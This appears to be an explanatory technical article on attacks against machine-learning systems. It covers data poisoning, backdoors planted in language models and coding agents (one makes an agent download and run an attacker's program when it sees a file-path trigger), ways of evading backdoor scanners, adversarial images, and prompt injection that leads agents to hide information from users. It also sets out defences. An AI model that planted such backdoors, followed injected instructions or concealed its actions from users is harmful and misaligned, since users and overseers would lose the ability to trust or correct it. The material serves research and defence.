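In federated learning, participants train copies of a model on their own data and send only the resulting weight changes to a server, which combines them. This keeps the data private but also prevents the server from inspecting it.

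Suppose ten cars train the road-sign classifier this way and the server averages their changes. One weight is 2.0, and nine honest cars each propose adding 0.1. An attacker controls the tenth car and sends a change of −10.9 to bring the weight down to 1.0. The average change is (0.9 − 10.9)/10 = −1, so the attack succeeds. If the server limits each change to a magnitude of 0.5, the average becomes (0.9 − 0.5)/10 = 0.04, and the weight rises to 2.04 instead.

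Real attackers can adapt to such limits. Vassilev and colleagues report that many of the rules that servers use to reject suspicious updates fail when the attacker keeps each update within the accepted range. Limiting the size of updates and adding random noise both help, but they usually reduce accuracy. However, attackers usually need to control a large share of the participants to degrade the whole model, and most backdoors fade if the compromised participants stop contributing regularly. A backdoor lasts longer if the attacker puts it in weights that the model seldom uses.

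### Poisoning as a two-level problem

An attacker who poisons data does not set the weights directly. The attacker chooses examples, and the victim's training then turns them into weights. Researchers write this as one optimisation inside another:

maximise A(θ*) over D_p in P, where θ* = argmin over θ of L(θ; D_c ∪ D_p)

D_c is the clean data, D_p is the attacker's additions, and P is the set of additions the attacker can make, for example one picture. The victim chooses the weights θ* that minimise the training loss L on the combined data. A measures how well the trained model serves the attacker. The attacker solves the outer problem knowing that the victim will solve the inner one.

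Suppose a classifier distinguishes speed-limit signs from stop signs using a single score for how red each picture is. Its training data contains three speed-limit signs, which score 1, 2 and 3, and three stop signs, which score 7, 8 and 9. Training sets the centre of each category to the average of its examples, because the average minimises the sum of squared distances to them. The centres are therefore 2 and 8. The classifier assigns a new picture to the category with the nearer centre, so the boundary lies at 5.

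The attacker wants a faded stop sign with a score of 5.5 to come out as a speed limit, and may add one picture with score p and the label "speed limit". The speed-limit centre moves to (6 + p)/4, and the boundary moves to

b = ½ · [(6 + p)/4 + 8] = 4.75 + p/8

Any p above 6 is enough. With p = 8, the boundary moves to 5.75 and the classifier misreads the faded sign. It still classifies all six original pictures correctly, so a test on similar pictures would show nothing wrong.

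The added picture is still a visible mistake, because it shows a stop sign with the wrong label. In a clean-label attack, the attacker cannot choose the labels and must rely on correctly labelled examples. Here the attacker could contribute a picture of a real, exceptionally bright red stop sign with a score of 13. An honest clerk labels it "stop", which moves the stop centre from 8 to 9.25 and the boundary to 5.625. The faded sign is again classified as a speed limit, although every training label is correct. NIST gives malware detection as a realistic setting, because anyone can submit a file to a shared database while antivirus programs supply the label.

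For a neural network, the inner problem has no closed-form solution, so attackers approximate it or design the poison against a substitute model and hope that it also works on the victim's. Flipping labels requires no knowledge of the model but may require changing a large share of the data. Availability attacks are easy to notice because accuracy drops. Targeted attacks are much harder to stop, and Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof that no defence can work in general when the attacker targets a whole subgroup of inputs, such as faded signs.

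### What a backdoor adds

A targeted attack might make the classifier misread one particular stop sign, while a backdoor makes it misread any stop sign with a trigger, such as a small yellow square in the corner. The classifier f is correct for ordinary inputs, but f(T(x)) = t for nearly every x, where T adds the trigger and t is the attacker's chosen answer. BadNets (2017), the first backdoor poisoning attack, stamped a small patch on some of the training pictures and changed their labels to t. Later attacks have used sunglasses and earrings as triggers against face recognition.

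ETSI separates backdoors from poisoning because a backdoor attacker must also present a trigger at inference. It adds that a backdoor does not require poisoning, since a model can inherit one from the model it was adapted from. An attacker can also put a backdoor in the architecture, the compiler or the chip. NIST instead treats backdoors as a kind of poisoning, even those in the architecture.

An experiment from October 2026 does not fit ETSI's definition well. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used file paths containing the word "anthropic" as the trigger for a backdoor in an AI agent that runs commands on a computer. On an Anthropic computer, an employee's ordinary request would contain such a path and activate the backdoor without any further action by the attacker. The trigger also need not be part of the input. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites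 work in which fine-tuning the model activates the backdoor. A more accurate definition of a backdoor is therefore hidden behaviour that depends on a chosen condition, regardless of who brings that condition about.

### Getting poison into web data

Large language models first learn from web text, in a phase called pretraining. Anyone can publish on the web, and there is too much text for anyone to read it all. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues studied how much it would cost an outsider to exploit this. Many picture datasets are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy an expired domain on the list and serve different pictures to everyone who downloads the dataset later. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) gives the group's best-known estimate, about $60 to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 of its 400 million pictures. The group also estimated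 that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia.

These estimates concern access to the raw data. Developers discard much of what they collect, and the poison may go with it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, followed a more widely available route, the comment sections of ordinary websites, through to the finished training set. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then inserted short questions and answers into saved copies of those pages and ran standard software for extracting and filtering text. The poison survived extraction on 71.9% of the pages, and 5.5% of those pages then passed the filters:

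0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

An attacker who tried to comment on pages at random would reach the training data about 13 times in 10,000 attempts. The archive is so large that even this small fraction would affect more documents than Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3, a public training set. Advertisements also let outsiders put text on other people's pages, but they did not work because crawlers do not capture their content as text. The researchers posted nothing on live websites, so their figure does not account for spam filters and moderators and may be too high.

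### How many documents it takes

In the redness example, extra clean data protects the classifier because the number of mislabelled pictures an attacker needs grows in proportion to it. With 300 speed-limit pictures instead of three, and an average score of 2, the attacker would need more than 60 mislabelled pictures with a score of 8 to move the boundary past 5.5. Researchers long assumed the same was true of language models and measured poison as a percentage of the training data.

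*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption by training 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred randomly chosen word fragments. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish.

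The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although those 250 made up 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and only 0.00016% for the largest. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. An increase of 50 meant noticeable damage, and the trigger raised it by more than 200. The researchers also fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that included a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again determined success, whether there were 1,000 or 100,000 clean examples.

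The likely reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so it gives the model no evidence against the attacker's rule. In the redness example, by contrast, every clean speed-limit picture pulls the centre back. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports results that fit this explanation. It describes models fine-tuned to favour a particular religion, politician or country, mostly without any trigger. A set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one with 4,000 and 6,000, so success here depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than their number. The "about 250 documents" finding therefore applies to one kind of backdoor and should not be extended to poisoning in general.

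The output the attacker chooses also affects how well poisoning works. *PoisonForge* (2026) used ten poisoned fine-tuning examples to make models insert items of a certain type into their answers. Models trained on seven different years produced an average of 39 different years, most of which were not in the poisoned examples. With people's names, the models mostly repeated the two or three they had seen. Longer target outputs were harder to plant. In a test on models that reason step by step, *Thought-Transfer* (2026) needed to poison 2% of the data for a success rate above 80%.

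Nobody has yet shown that 250 documents of a kind that survives data cleaning would be enough to poison a model. At a 0.13% chance of inclusion, placing 250 documents would take about 190,000 attempted comments, which is well within reach of automated software. Graf and colleagues make a similar calculation, but the comments that survived their filters were readable questions and answers of about 37 words, while the 250 documents were long and half gibberish. They also tested a further step that some developers use, in which a language model rewrites the training text. This step removed the gibberish attack but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims.

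### Survival through later training

After pretraining, developers train a model to hold conversations, refuse dangerous requests and use tools. They control the data for this post-training more closely, and it might remove behavior the model learned from poisoned data. Souly and colleagues did not test this, but they found that further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

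Hu and colleagues pretrained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words), of which 0.1% came from poisoned documents, and then turned them into command-line agents using only clean data. The backdoor was a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server, so the attacker could change the program at any time without modifying the model again.

The researchers wrote some of the poisoned documents as sample conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the command. Others stated the rule as a fact, for instance in a programmer's note about a routine repair. The plain statements worked far better. With the file-path trigger, the largest model's final success rate was 92.7%, against 3.2% for the sample conversations. The researchers suggest that clean post-training overwrites a habit of responding in a certain way more easily than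 a belief about what a situation requires.

The table gives final success rates for the plain statements, with either a file path or a rare string of symbols as the trigger.

| Parameters | File path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These rates overstate how often a single attempt works, because a request counts as a success if the agent produces the command at least once in 32 attempts. If attempts were independent and each had a 2% chance of producing the command, a request would count as a success 48% of the time. The researchers justify the measure by pointing out that a deployed agent encounters the same trigger many times. Without the trigger, the poisoned models almost never produced the command, and they did as well as clean models on standard tests.

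The attack also used a large number of poisoned documents, about 500,000. With 2,500, the rare string still worked on 1.4% of requests, but with twenty times as many it worked on only 0.8%, so chance evidently had a large effect on these single training runs. The dangerous attack, which runs a program, is still much harder to carry out than the one that produces gibberish.

Another 2026 result suggests the opposite effect of model size. Graf and colleagues poisoned models with comments praising one company over its competitor. Before post-training, the poison raised the preference for the favoured company by about 19 percentage points in both the smallest model (65 million parameters) and the largest (1.3 billion). After post-training, 7.4 points remained in the smallest and 2.6 in the largest. Both groups' findings may be right, because a preference between companies has no trigger and affects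 ordinary answers, which post-training reshapes, whereas clean post-training data would rarely contain the particular string that triggers a backdoor. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) adds that sensitivity to poison depends on how far training has progressed as well as on size, so there may be no single trend across model sizes.

None of these experiments shows that an outsider has put a harmful backdoor into a leading commercial model. Such models are much larger than any tested here, and their developers use private filters and extra training phases. Outsiders can't measure how these affect poisoned data. The real incidents that Vassilev and colleagues list involve systems that kept learning after release. One is the 2016 chatbot. In another, attackers sent millions of emails to corrupt Gmail's spam filter. Others submitted many similar samples of a ransomware family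 to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, to make it misclassify that family.

### Accidents, artists and authorised triggers

ETSI writes that data can also become "poisoned" by accident, through careless collection, but its own definition requires an attacker with an aim. "Degraded", which ETSI offers as an alternative, is the better word for accidents. A careless clerk who mislabels one stop sign moves the boundary as far as a malicious one would, but careless errors tend to go in both directions. If the clerk also labels a speed-limit sign with a score of 2 as "stop", the centres become 3.5 and 6.5, and the boundary returns to 5. An attacker's errors all push the boundary the same way, and the attacker can design them to pass a filter. The repair may be the same in both cases, but a defender who has tested a filter only on honest mistakes knows little about how it will perform against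 an attack.

Some artists alter their own pictures before posting them, with changes that viewers barely notice, so that a model trained on them without permission learns false associations. This counts as poisoning under both definitions, even though the artists do not break into any system, because they want the trained model to behave in a way its designer did not intend. Their ownership of the pictures does not affect the classification because the damage is to the model's integrity. Ownership does matter for judging whether the artist or the developer is in the wrong, and it suggests an unusually simple defence, which is to leave out the work of people who have not agreed to its use.

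An artist who alters images only to stop a model from imitating one style is closer to withholding data than to corrupting it. Alterations that make the model draw cats when users ask for dogs harm people who have no part in the dispute. A company that posts praise of its own products is similarly hard to classify, because its text may be identical to the poison in Graf and colleagues' experiment, and only the purpose distinguishes poisoning from advertising.

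Developers sometimes build hidden behaviours into their own models. The makers of the Gaperon language models, which *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examines, added language-switching backdoors during pretraining for research. Other developers add secret triggers as fingerprints so they can later prove that a model is theirs. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) finds that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a Chinese model, behaves differently on politically sensitive topics and attributes this to deliberate training. The designer intended all of these behaviours, so none is poisoning in ETSI's sense. But a company that downloads such a model without knowing about them still gets hidden behaviour that someone else controls. An analyst should therefore record who authorised a behaviour separately from how it works.

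### Provenance

Provenance is a record of where data came from and who has handled it. If the publisher of a list of pictures includes a fingerprint of each file, users can detect when a domain's new owner has changed the pictures. Graf and colleagues propose giving less weight to pages where anyone can comment without logging in, treating comments separately from the main text, and comparing copies of a page saved at different times to find suspicious additions.

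Such a record, like a signature on a model, identifies a source but does not show that the content is true, so it would not stop the labelling clerk. It would still help after an attack. NIST describes "poison forensics", which traces a model's observed misbehaviour back to the training examples responsible.

### Filtering and robust training

Filters remove suspicious examples before training. One early method adds each example in turn and rejects it if the model's accuracy falls. In the redness example, this would catch the mislabelled picture only if the test set contained a stop sign with a score between 5 and 5.75.

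*TraceGuard* (2026) gives a general argument that filtering should be possible. For an attack to succeed, the poisoned examples must together push the model towards the attacker's goal by more than some minimum amount, so at least one pattern they share must be frequent or influential enough to produce that push. Weakening the pattern to hide it also makes the attack less effective.

The argument establishes that a trace exists, but the trace can be hard to find. Draganov and colleagues told a "teacher" model to secretly love, for example, the United Kingdom while briefly answering thousands of everyday prompts. They deleted every answer that mentioned the country or seemed to praise it. The remaining answers looked harmless, such as a conversion of 15 degrees Celsius to 59 Fahrenheit, yet other models trained on them began to name the United Kingdom as their favourite. The attack survived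 11 defences, including a filter built with exact knowledge of how the attack worked and a model that paraphrased every answer. A classifier trained to recognise the poison was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among its five categories.

In the main experiments, however, every example in the dataset was poisoned, so the result is more worrying for a developer who gets a whole dataset from one dishonest supplier than for one who risks a few bad documents among millions. The strength of the effect also varied widely, with the preference for Ronald Reagan reaching 96% in one model and 6% in another.

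A developer can limit the effect of any single training example instead of trying to detect poisoned ones. One method divides the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each, and chooses the output by majority vote. Suppose 100 models classify a picture, with 70 votes for "stop" and 30 for "speed limit". Each poisoned training picture falls in only one part and can change at most one vote, so an attacker needs at least 20 of them to produce a tie, however they are chosen. But each model is trained on only a hundredth of the data, which makes the method impractical for large language models.

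### Searching for the trigger

A buyer who receives only the finished model can check it for a backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that uses three signs. Poisoned models tend to repeat parts of the poisoned training data when prompted with the special markers that structure a conversation. They also concentrate on the trigger almost independently of the surrounding text, and they often respond to incomplete versions of the trigger. The scanner collects the repeated text, cuts it into candidate phrases and ranks them by how the model reacts.

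According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That is a small sample, and even a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would pass such a test about 5% of the time. The scanner also requires access to the weights and works less well when the harmful output varies. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* looked for signs of poisoning in unprompted text from a model whose backdoor responds to a topic, Harry Potter, instead of a fixed phrase. Only one of the 512 texts had anything to do with the backdoor.

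*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, November 2026) describes a method that recovers part of a backdoor's trigger by analysing the weights without running the model. The method worked on all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models. Khilar then tried to evade it by leaving the layers it examines out of the backdoor training and filling them with noise. The method found none of 16 triggers in this test, although the backdoors worked as well as before.

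Vassilev and colleagues cite a result that a backdoor cannot be distinguished from a natural regularity in the data without assumptions about the attack. A network learns a planted association between yellow squares and "speed limit" in the same way it learns that red octagons mean "stop". Every trigger search therefore assumes something about the attack, such as that the trigger is a fixed phrase or the strongest pattern in the data, and an attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it.

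Some defences avoid the search by watching for the harmful behaviour. Simple detectors that read a model's internal calculations have recognised when a deliberately backdoored model was about to misbehave, without knowing the trigger. For agents, Hu and colleagues recommend checking each command before it runs, restricting what the agent may do and asking a person to approve risky actions. Watching for harmful behaviour works when the act is recognisable, such as a command to download and run an unknown program. A false "speed limit" from the road-sign classifier looks the same as a true one, so the carmaker would need a second source, such as a map, to catch it.

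## Evasion, prompt injection and resource exhaustion

An attacker who poisons a model must reach the model, its data or its tools before the model goes into use. For evasion, prompt injection and energy-latency attacks, the attacker only has to send an input to an intact model, or influence an input that someone else sends. Evasion produces a wrong output, prompt injection makes a language model follow the attacker's instructions, and an energy-latency attack makes the system waste time and power.

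### Evasion as a bounded change

In an evasion attack, which ETSI also calls an input attack, the attacker alters an input at inference so that the model gets it wrong. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. If the classifier f gives a picture x its correct label y, the attacker looks for a change δ such that

f(x + δ) ≠ y, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The symbol ‖δ‖∞ stands for the largest change to any single number in the input, and ε is the limit on that change. Digital images usually store brightness in 255 steps, so ε = 8/255 lets the attacker shift each value by up to eight steps. In a targeted attack, the attacker also chooses the wrong answer t and requires f(x + δ) = t.

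The limit keeps the change hard to see and lets researchers compare attacks, but real attackers can ignore it. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of fake login pages that passed 4,600 uncertain cases to human analysts. About 100 of these were adversarial examples, made simply by cropping, masking or blurring the pictures. In another case, a man used wigs to get fake driving licences past a face recognition service. Both cases fit ETSI's definition, which sets no limit on the size of the change.

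### Why many tiny changes add up

A linear classifier shows how an invisible change can reverse a decision. Suppose it multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a weight and adds up the results:

s = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ

Suppose a linear classifier labels a picture "stop" if its score is positive and "speed limit" if it is negative. The picture has 10,000 pixels, every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and a certain stop sign scores 0.3. The attacker darkens each pixel that has a positive weight by one brightness step (1/255, or about 0.0039) and brightens each pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by about 0.000039, and together they lower it by about 0.39. The new score is about −0.09, so the classifier labels the stop sign a speed limit.

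If the picture had only 100 pixels and the same score, the same attack would lower the score by only 0.0039 and fail. To succeed, the attacker would have to shift every pixel by 77 steps, which anyone would notice. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) points out that, in general, the score moves by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixels. The effect on the score therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though the limit ε stays the same.

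Random noise of the same strength is almost harmless because its effects mostly cancel out. For 10,000 pixels, the typical total effect is 0.01 × 0.0039 × √10,000, or 0.0039, which is a hundredth of what an attacker achieves by choosing the direction of each pixel's change. A classifier can therefore handle dirty lenses and bad weather but still fail against an attacker.

A neural network has no single list of weights that link pixels to its answer, but an attacker who knows the network can calculate how its loss J responds to each pixel. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method moves every pixel one small step in the direction that raises the loss:

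δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

At ε = 0.25, the changes to handwritten digits are visible but leave the digits readable. In tests, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

One explanation for why networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples is that they behave too much like linear classifiers. Later measurements count against this as a full explanation. A common type of network divides its input space into many regions and is exactly linear within each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a picture and its adversarial version usually lie in different regions, and that the network is less linear along the attacker's direction than along a random one. The arithmetic behind the linear explanation holds for linear classifiers, and the attack method based on it works on networks, but researchers still disagree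 about why. Another explanation is that networks rely on patterns that help predict the label but that people cannot see.

### Stickers on road signs

A printed attack has to work from many distances and angles, through a camera that may not register tiny changes. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, whose experiment is the source of ETSI's road-sign example, designed black and white stickers that look like graffiti. They first calculated a change that covered the whole sign, to see which areas affected the classifier most, and then confined the stickers to those areas. The final calculation minimised

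λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + average over i of J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), t)

M is a mask that limits the change to the stickers, and λ sets how much their size counts. NPS penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. The last term measures how far the classifier's output is from the attacker's chosen answer t, averaged over many pictures xᵢ of the sign. Tᵢ adjusts the stickers to the viewpoint of each picture.

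Stickers on a real stop sign made a classifier label it as a 45 mph speed limit sign in all the laboratory pictures and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. However, the researchers had built the classifier and knew its weights. The software also cropped each picture to the sign beforehand, so the classifier never had to find a sign in a street scene.

Commercial cars have proved much harder to fool. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried three published methods, including Eykholt and colleagues', on four car models from leading brands in the United States. They designed stickers using publicly available models and tested whether the stickers kept the cars from detecting stop signs and 25 mph signs. Of 30 combinations of car, sign, method and public model, 28 had no effect and two worked reliably. The overall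 success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

One likely reason is that the cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have driven past it. To hide a sign, the stickers must work at every moment when the car could detect it. If they work 90% of the time and the car has 20 independent chances to detect the sign, the attack succeeds with a probability of 0.9²⁰, or 12%. Memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a nonexistent sign, because one false detection is enough. With a 10% chance at each of 20 moments, that attack succeeds 88% of the time. Real figures would be less extreme because successive video frames resemble each other. Still, when Wang and colleagues took memory into account, the success rates of some hiding attacks fell from a reported 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model. The 84.8%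 of frames in the older experiment is therefore a poor guide to how often a car would miss the sign.

### Pictures that fool large commercial models

Attackers have done better against general-purpose models that accept pictures and text. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) attacked commercial models using techniques known for about a decade, without access to the models' weights. They worked on several public CLIP models, which turn pictures and text into lists of numbers that are similar when the meanings are similar. They altered each picture, usually by no more than 8/255 per pixel value, until its numbers resembled those of a target they had chosen, then gave it to the commercial models. This transfer attack works because models trained separately tend to share weaknesses.

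In one test, the researchers altered eight photographs of well-known historical events to resemble the phrase "fake news" and asked six models whether the events were real. The share of wrong answers ranged from 37.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 100% for a version of Gemini 3 Pro. In another test, they made 90 altered portraits of ten celebrities. Four models failed to recognise the real person in 84% to 96% of cases but named the attacker's chosen substitute in only 22% to 54%, so hiding an identity was much easier than replacing it. Pictures with prominent text were harder to disguise, probably because the models could still read the words.

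Earlier attacks matched only the final layer of the public models. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, found that a group of late layers carries much the same meaning and sometimes resembles the target's own layers more closely, so they matched all of these at once. Their pictures fooled ten leading commercial models 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 44.0% for an earlier method that used the same public models. Telling the targets to reason for longer did not reliably reduce their errors and sometimes made them worse. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows similar results through ordinary browser interfaces, where models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all described an altered picture of a panda as a dog.

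Attackers who post altered images online have an advantage over those who put stickers on physical objects, because a website delivers every altered pixel almost exactly as the attacker made it. People who see the image also notice nothing wrong, so a false answer about it from an assistant they trust may convince them.

An attacker who can query the target repeatedly can find a working alteration without relying on transfer, by watching how the labels or confidence scores change. This typically takes fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. Limiting queries slows this method but does not protect against a transfer attack, which may need only one query.

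### Defences against evasion

Adversarial training adds altered examples with their correct labels to the training data, and generates new ones as the model changes. In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiment, this reduced the error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86% or more. The adversarially trained model still made its wrong predictions with high confidence, and the test used only the simple one-step attack from its training. Training on stronger attacks makes a model more robust, but it takes more computation and usually reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs. The model may also remain vulnerable to kinds of changes it was not trained on.

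Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee. The system adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a share p of noisy copies come out as "stop", no change δ with a length below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is about 0.58. Spread evenly over 10,000 pixels, that allows a change of 0.0058 each, or about one and a half brightness steps. The guarantee would thus stop the one-step attack on the linear classifier. But a sticker that covers 400 pixels and changes each by 0.5 has a length of 10, far outside it. The noise also lowers accuracy, and running many copies takes time that a car may not have.

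Formal verification tries to prove that no input within the limit changes the answer. ETSI notes that checking every possible input is often intractable, so efficient methods calculate geometric bounds on the output instead. Even these methods do not yet scale to the largest models.

Many other defences have failed soon after publication. Vassilev and colleagues cite one group that bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and another that defeated 13 defences by designing an attack for each. They also cite a proof that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as classifying them correctly. Reported success against old attacks is therefore poor evidence that a defence will stop an attacker who knows about it.

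### Instructions and data in one channel

Prompt injection exploits the way language models receive instructions. A developer writes a system prompt describing the model's task and limits. The application combines this with the user's request and any documents, emails or web pages the task requires, and the model receives it all as one sequence of text. Labels may mark where each part begins, but the model follows them only because of its training, and nothing in its computation guarantees that it will treat a web page as data rather than as instructions.

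Vassilev and colleagues compare prompt injection to SQL injection, an attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers largely solved this by sending the command and the user's text separately. Language models have no equivalent fix, because their usefulness depends on interpreting instructions in ordinary language wherever they appear.

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and writes text that overrides the developer's instructions. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce something it is meant to refuse, such as help with a crime. In indirect prompt injection, a third party puts instructions into something the model will read later, and the user is often the victim. Suppose the road-sign supplier uses an AI agent to read drivers' fault reports, consult engineering files and draft replies. Anyone who can submit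 a report can include instructions that the agent may follow.

Evasion and prompt injection can both be delivered through an image. Zhang and colleagues point out that when evasion makes a model mistake one person for another, its answer still matches what it perceives. Training the model to refuse harmful requests does not prevent this error, because the request looks harmless. An injection instead changes which instructions the model follows. Images that carry injections also transfer less reliably between models than images that only cause misrecognition.

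### A means of entry

A single fault report with hidden instructions could violate any of the three security properties, depending on what the instructions ask for.

| Property | What the agent might do |
|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Copy part of an engineering file into its reply to the attacker |
| Integrity | Leave a serious fault out of its summary for the engineers |
| Availability | Carry out a long, pointless task before every answer, or stop using its search tool |

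Researchers have demonstrated indirect prompt injection attacks on availability, integrity and privacy, and NIST's taxonomy lists the technique under all three. It lists direct prompt injection under those three and under misuse, a fourth category for attackers who want the model's help with something its owner forbids. An analyst who records only "prompt injection" has therefore identified how the attacker got in but not the damage, which depends mainly on what the agent can read and do. If the supplier's agent could also release the monthly update, the same fault report might affect every car.

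### How often injections succeed

Two large public competitions have measured how well agents resist attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the first, in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules. More than 62,000 attempts, or about 3.4%, succeeded. Indirect injections succeeded more often than direct ones. The organisers then used a selection of the attacks as a benchmark, and most models failed nearly every type of test within ten queries. The 3.4% is low by comparison because it counts all the participants' failed attempts, while an agent fails the benchmark if any one of ten attacks succeeds.

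The second competition, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), tested only indirect injection. It had 41 scenarios in which agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker controls the text of a marketing email. The attack succeeds if the assistant marks an important contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary. In most scenarios, a successful attack also required the agent to conceal from the user that anything had gone wrong, a condition that earlier benchmarks did not include.

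The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more resistant. Some attack strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several model families.

Even the lowest rate is a risk, because an attacker can send many emails. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed 39% of the time. At 8.5%, at least one of ten would succeed 59% of the time. However, the participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to cause, which a real attacker would usually have to guess. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. They did not study attackers who adapt over several turns, and they switched off extended reasoning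 in most of the models, so the results may not apply to agents in normal use.

### Limiting what an agent can do

Developers train models to give the system prompt priority over the user and the user priority over documents. They also mark outside text as untrusted and run separate detectors that look for injected instructions. These measures make attacks less likely to succeed but do not guarantee protection. Dziemian and colleagues cite work in which attackers who adapted to the defences easily bypassed some with a reported attack success rate of zero. Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result that some prompt can trigger any behaviour a model has a nonzero chance of producing. They advise designers to assume that an agent exposed to untrusted text may follow it, and to limit the consequences.

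One defense against prompt injection is to divide the work between models with different permissions. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called CaMeL, in which one model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model reads the untrusted documents but cannot use tools or add steps to the plan. It can, for example, extract an address from an email. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks actions that break a policy, such as sending a confidential file to an address found in a stranger's email.

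On AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks for agents, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee in place, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. The gap is partly because some tasks require the agent to choose its next step based on what it has just read, which is difficult with a fixed plan. Someone also has to write the security policies. If they are too loose, the guarantee offers little protection, and if they are too strict, users face constant approval requests and may stop reading them.

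This design protects actions better than it protects content. If text in a fault report causes the second model to describe a dangerous defect as trivial, the plan still runs exactly as written, but the engineers receive a false summary. They would discover the error only by reading the original report or comparing it with data from the car.

### Attacks that exhaust resources

An energy-latency attack increases the energy or time needed to process each request, so the attacker needs far fewer requests than flooding a server would take. Vassilev and colleagues classify it as an availability attack that requires only query access to the model.

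The danger of resource exhaustion depends on how much the computation varies between inputs. A simple image classifier does nearly the same arithmetic for every image, so an attacker has little to gain. A language model runs the whole network for each token it produces, so an input that doubles the length of the answer roughly doubles the work. Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues introduced these attacks in *Sponge Examples* (2020), where they searched for inputs that maximised energy use or delay. The inputs they found increased energy consumption by a factor of 10 to 200, with the largest effects on language models.

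Reasoning models give attackers more scope for resource exhaustion because they write out long intermediate steps before they answer, and the user often sees only the answer. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) placed decoy problems in web text that a model would consult for an unrelated question. The model worked on the decoys and then answered the question correctly, but its responses were up to 18 times slower on one set of questions and up to 46 times slower on another. If token use rises in proportion, a question that normally takes 500 reasoning tokens could take 23,000, and the company that runs the application pays for them. Because the answer remains correct, checking its quality would not reveal the attack.

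OverThink is also a form of indirect prompt injection, which makes the usual defence of per-user quotas less effective. A quota on requests stops a flood from one account, and a quota on tokens stops that account from sending a few requests that each use many tokens. But when the decoy is on a web page, the extra tokens count against innocent users, who may use up their quotas and lose access.

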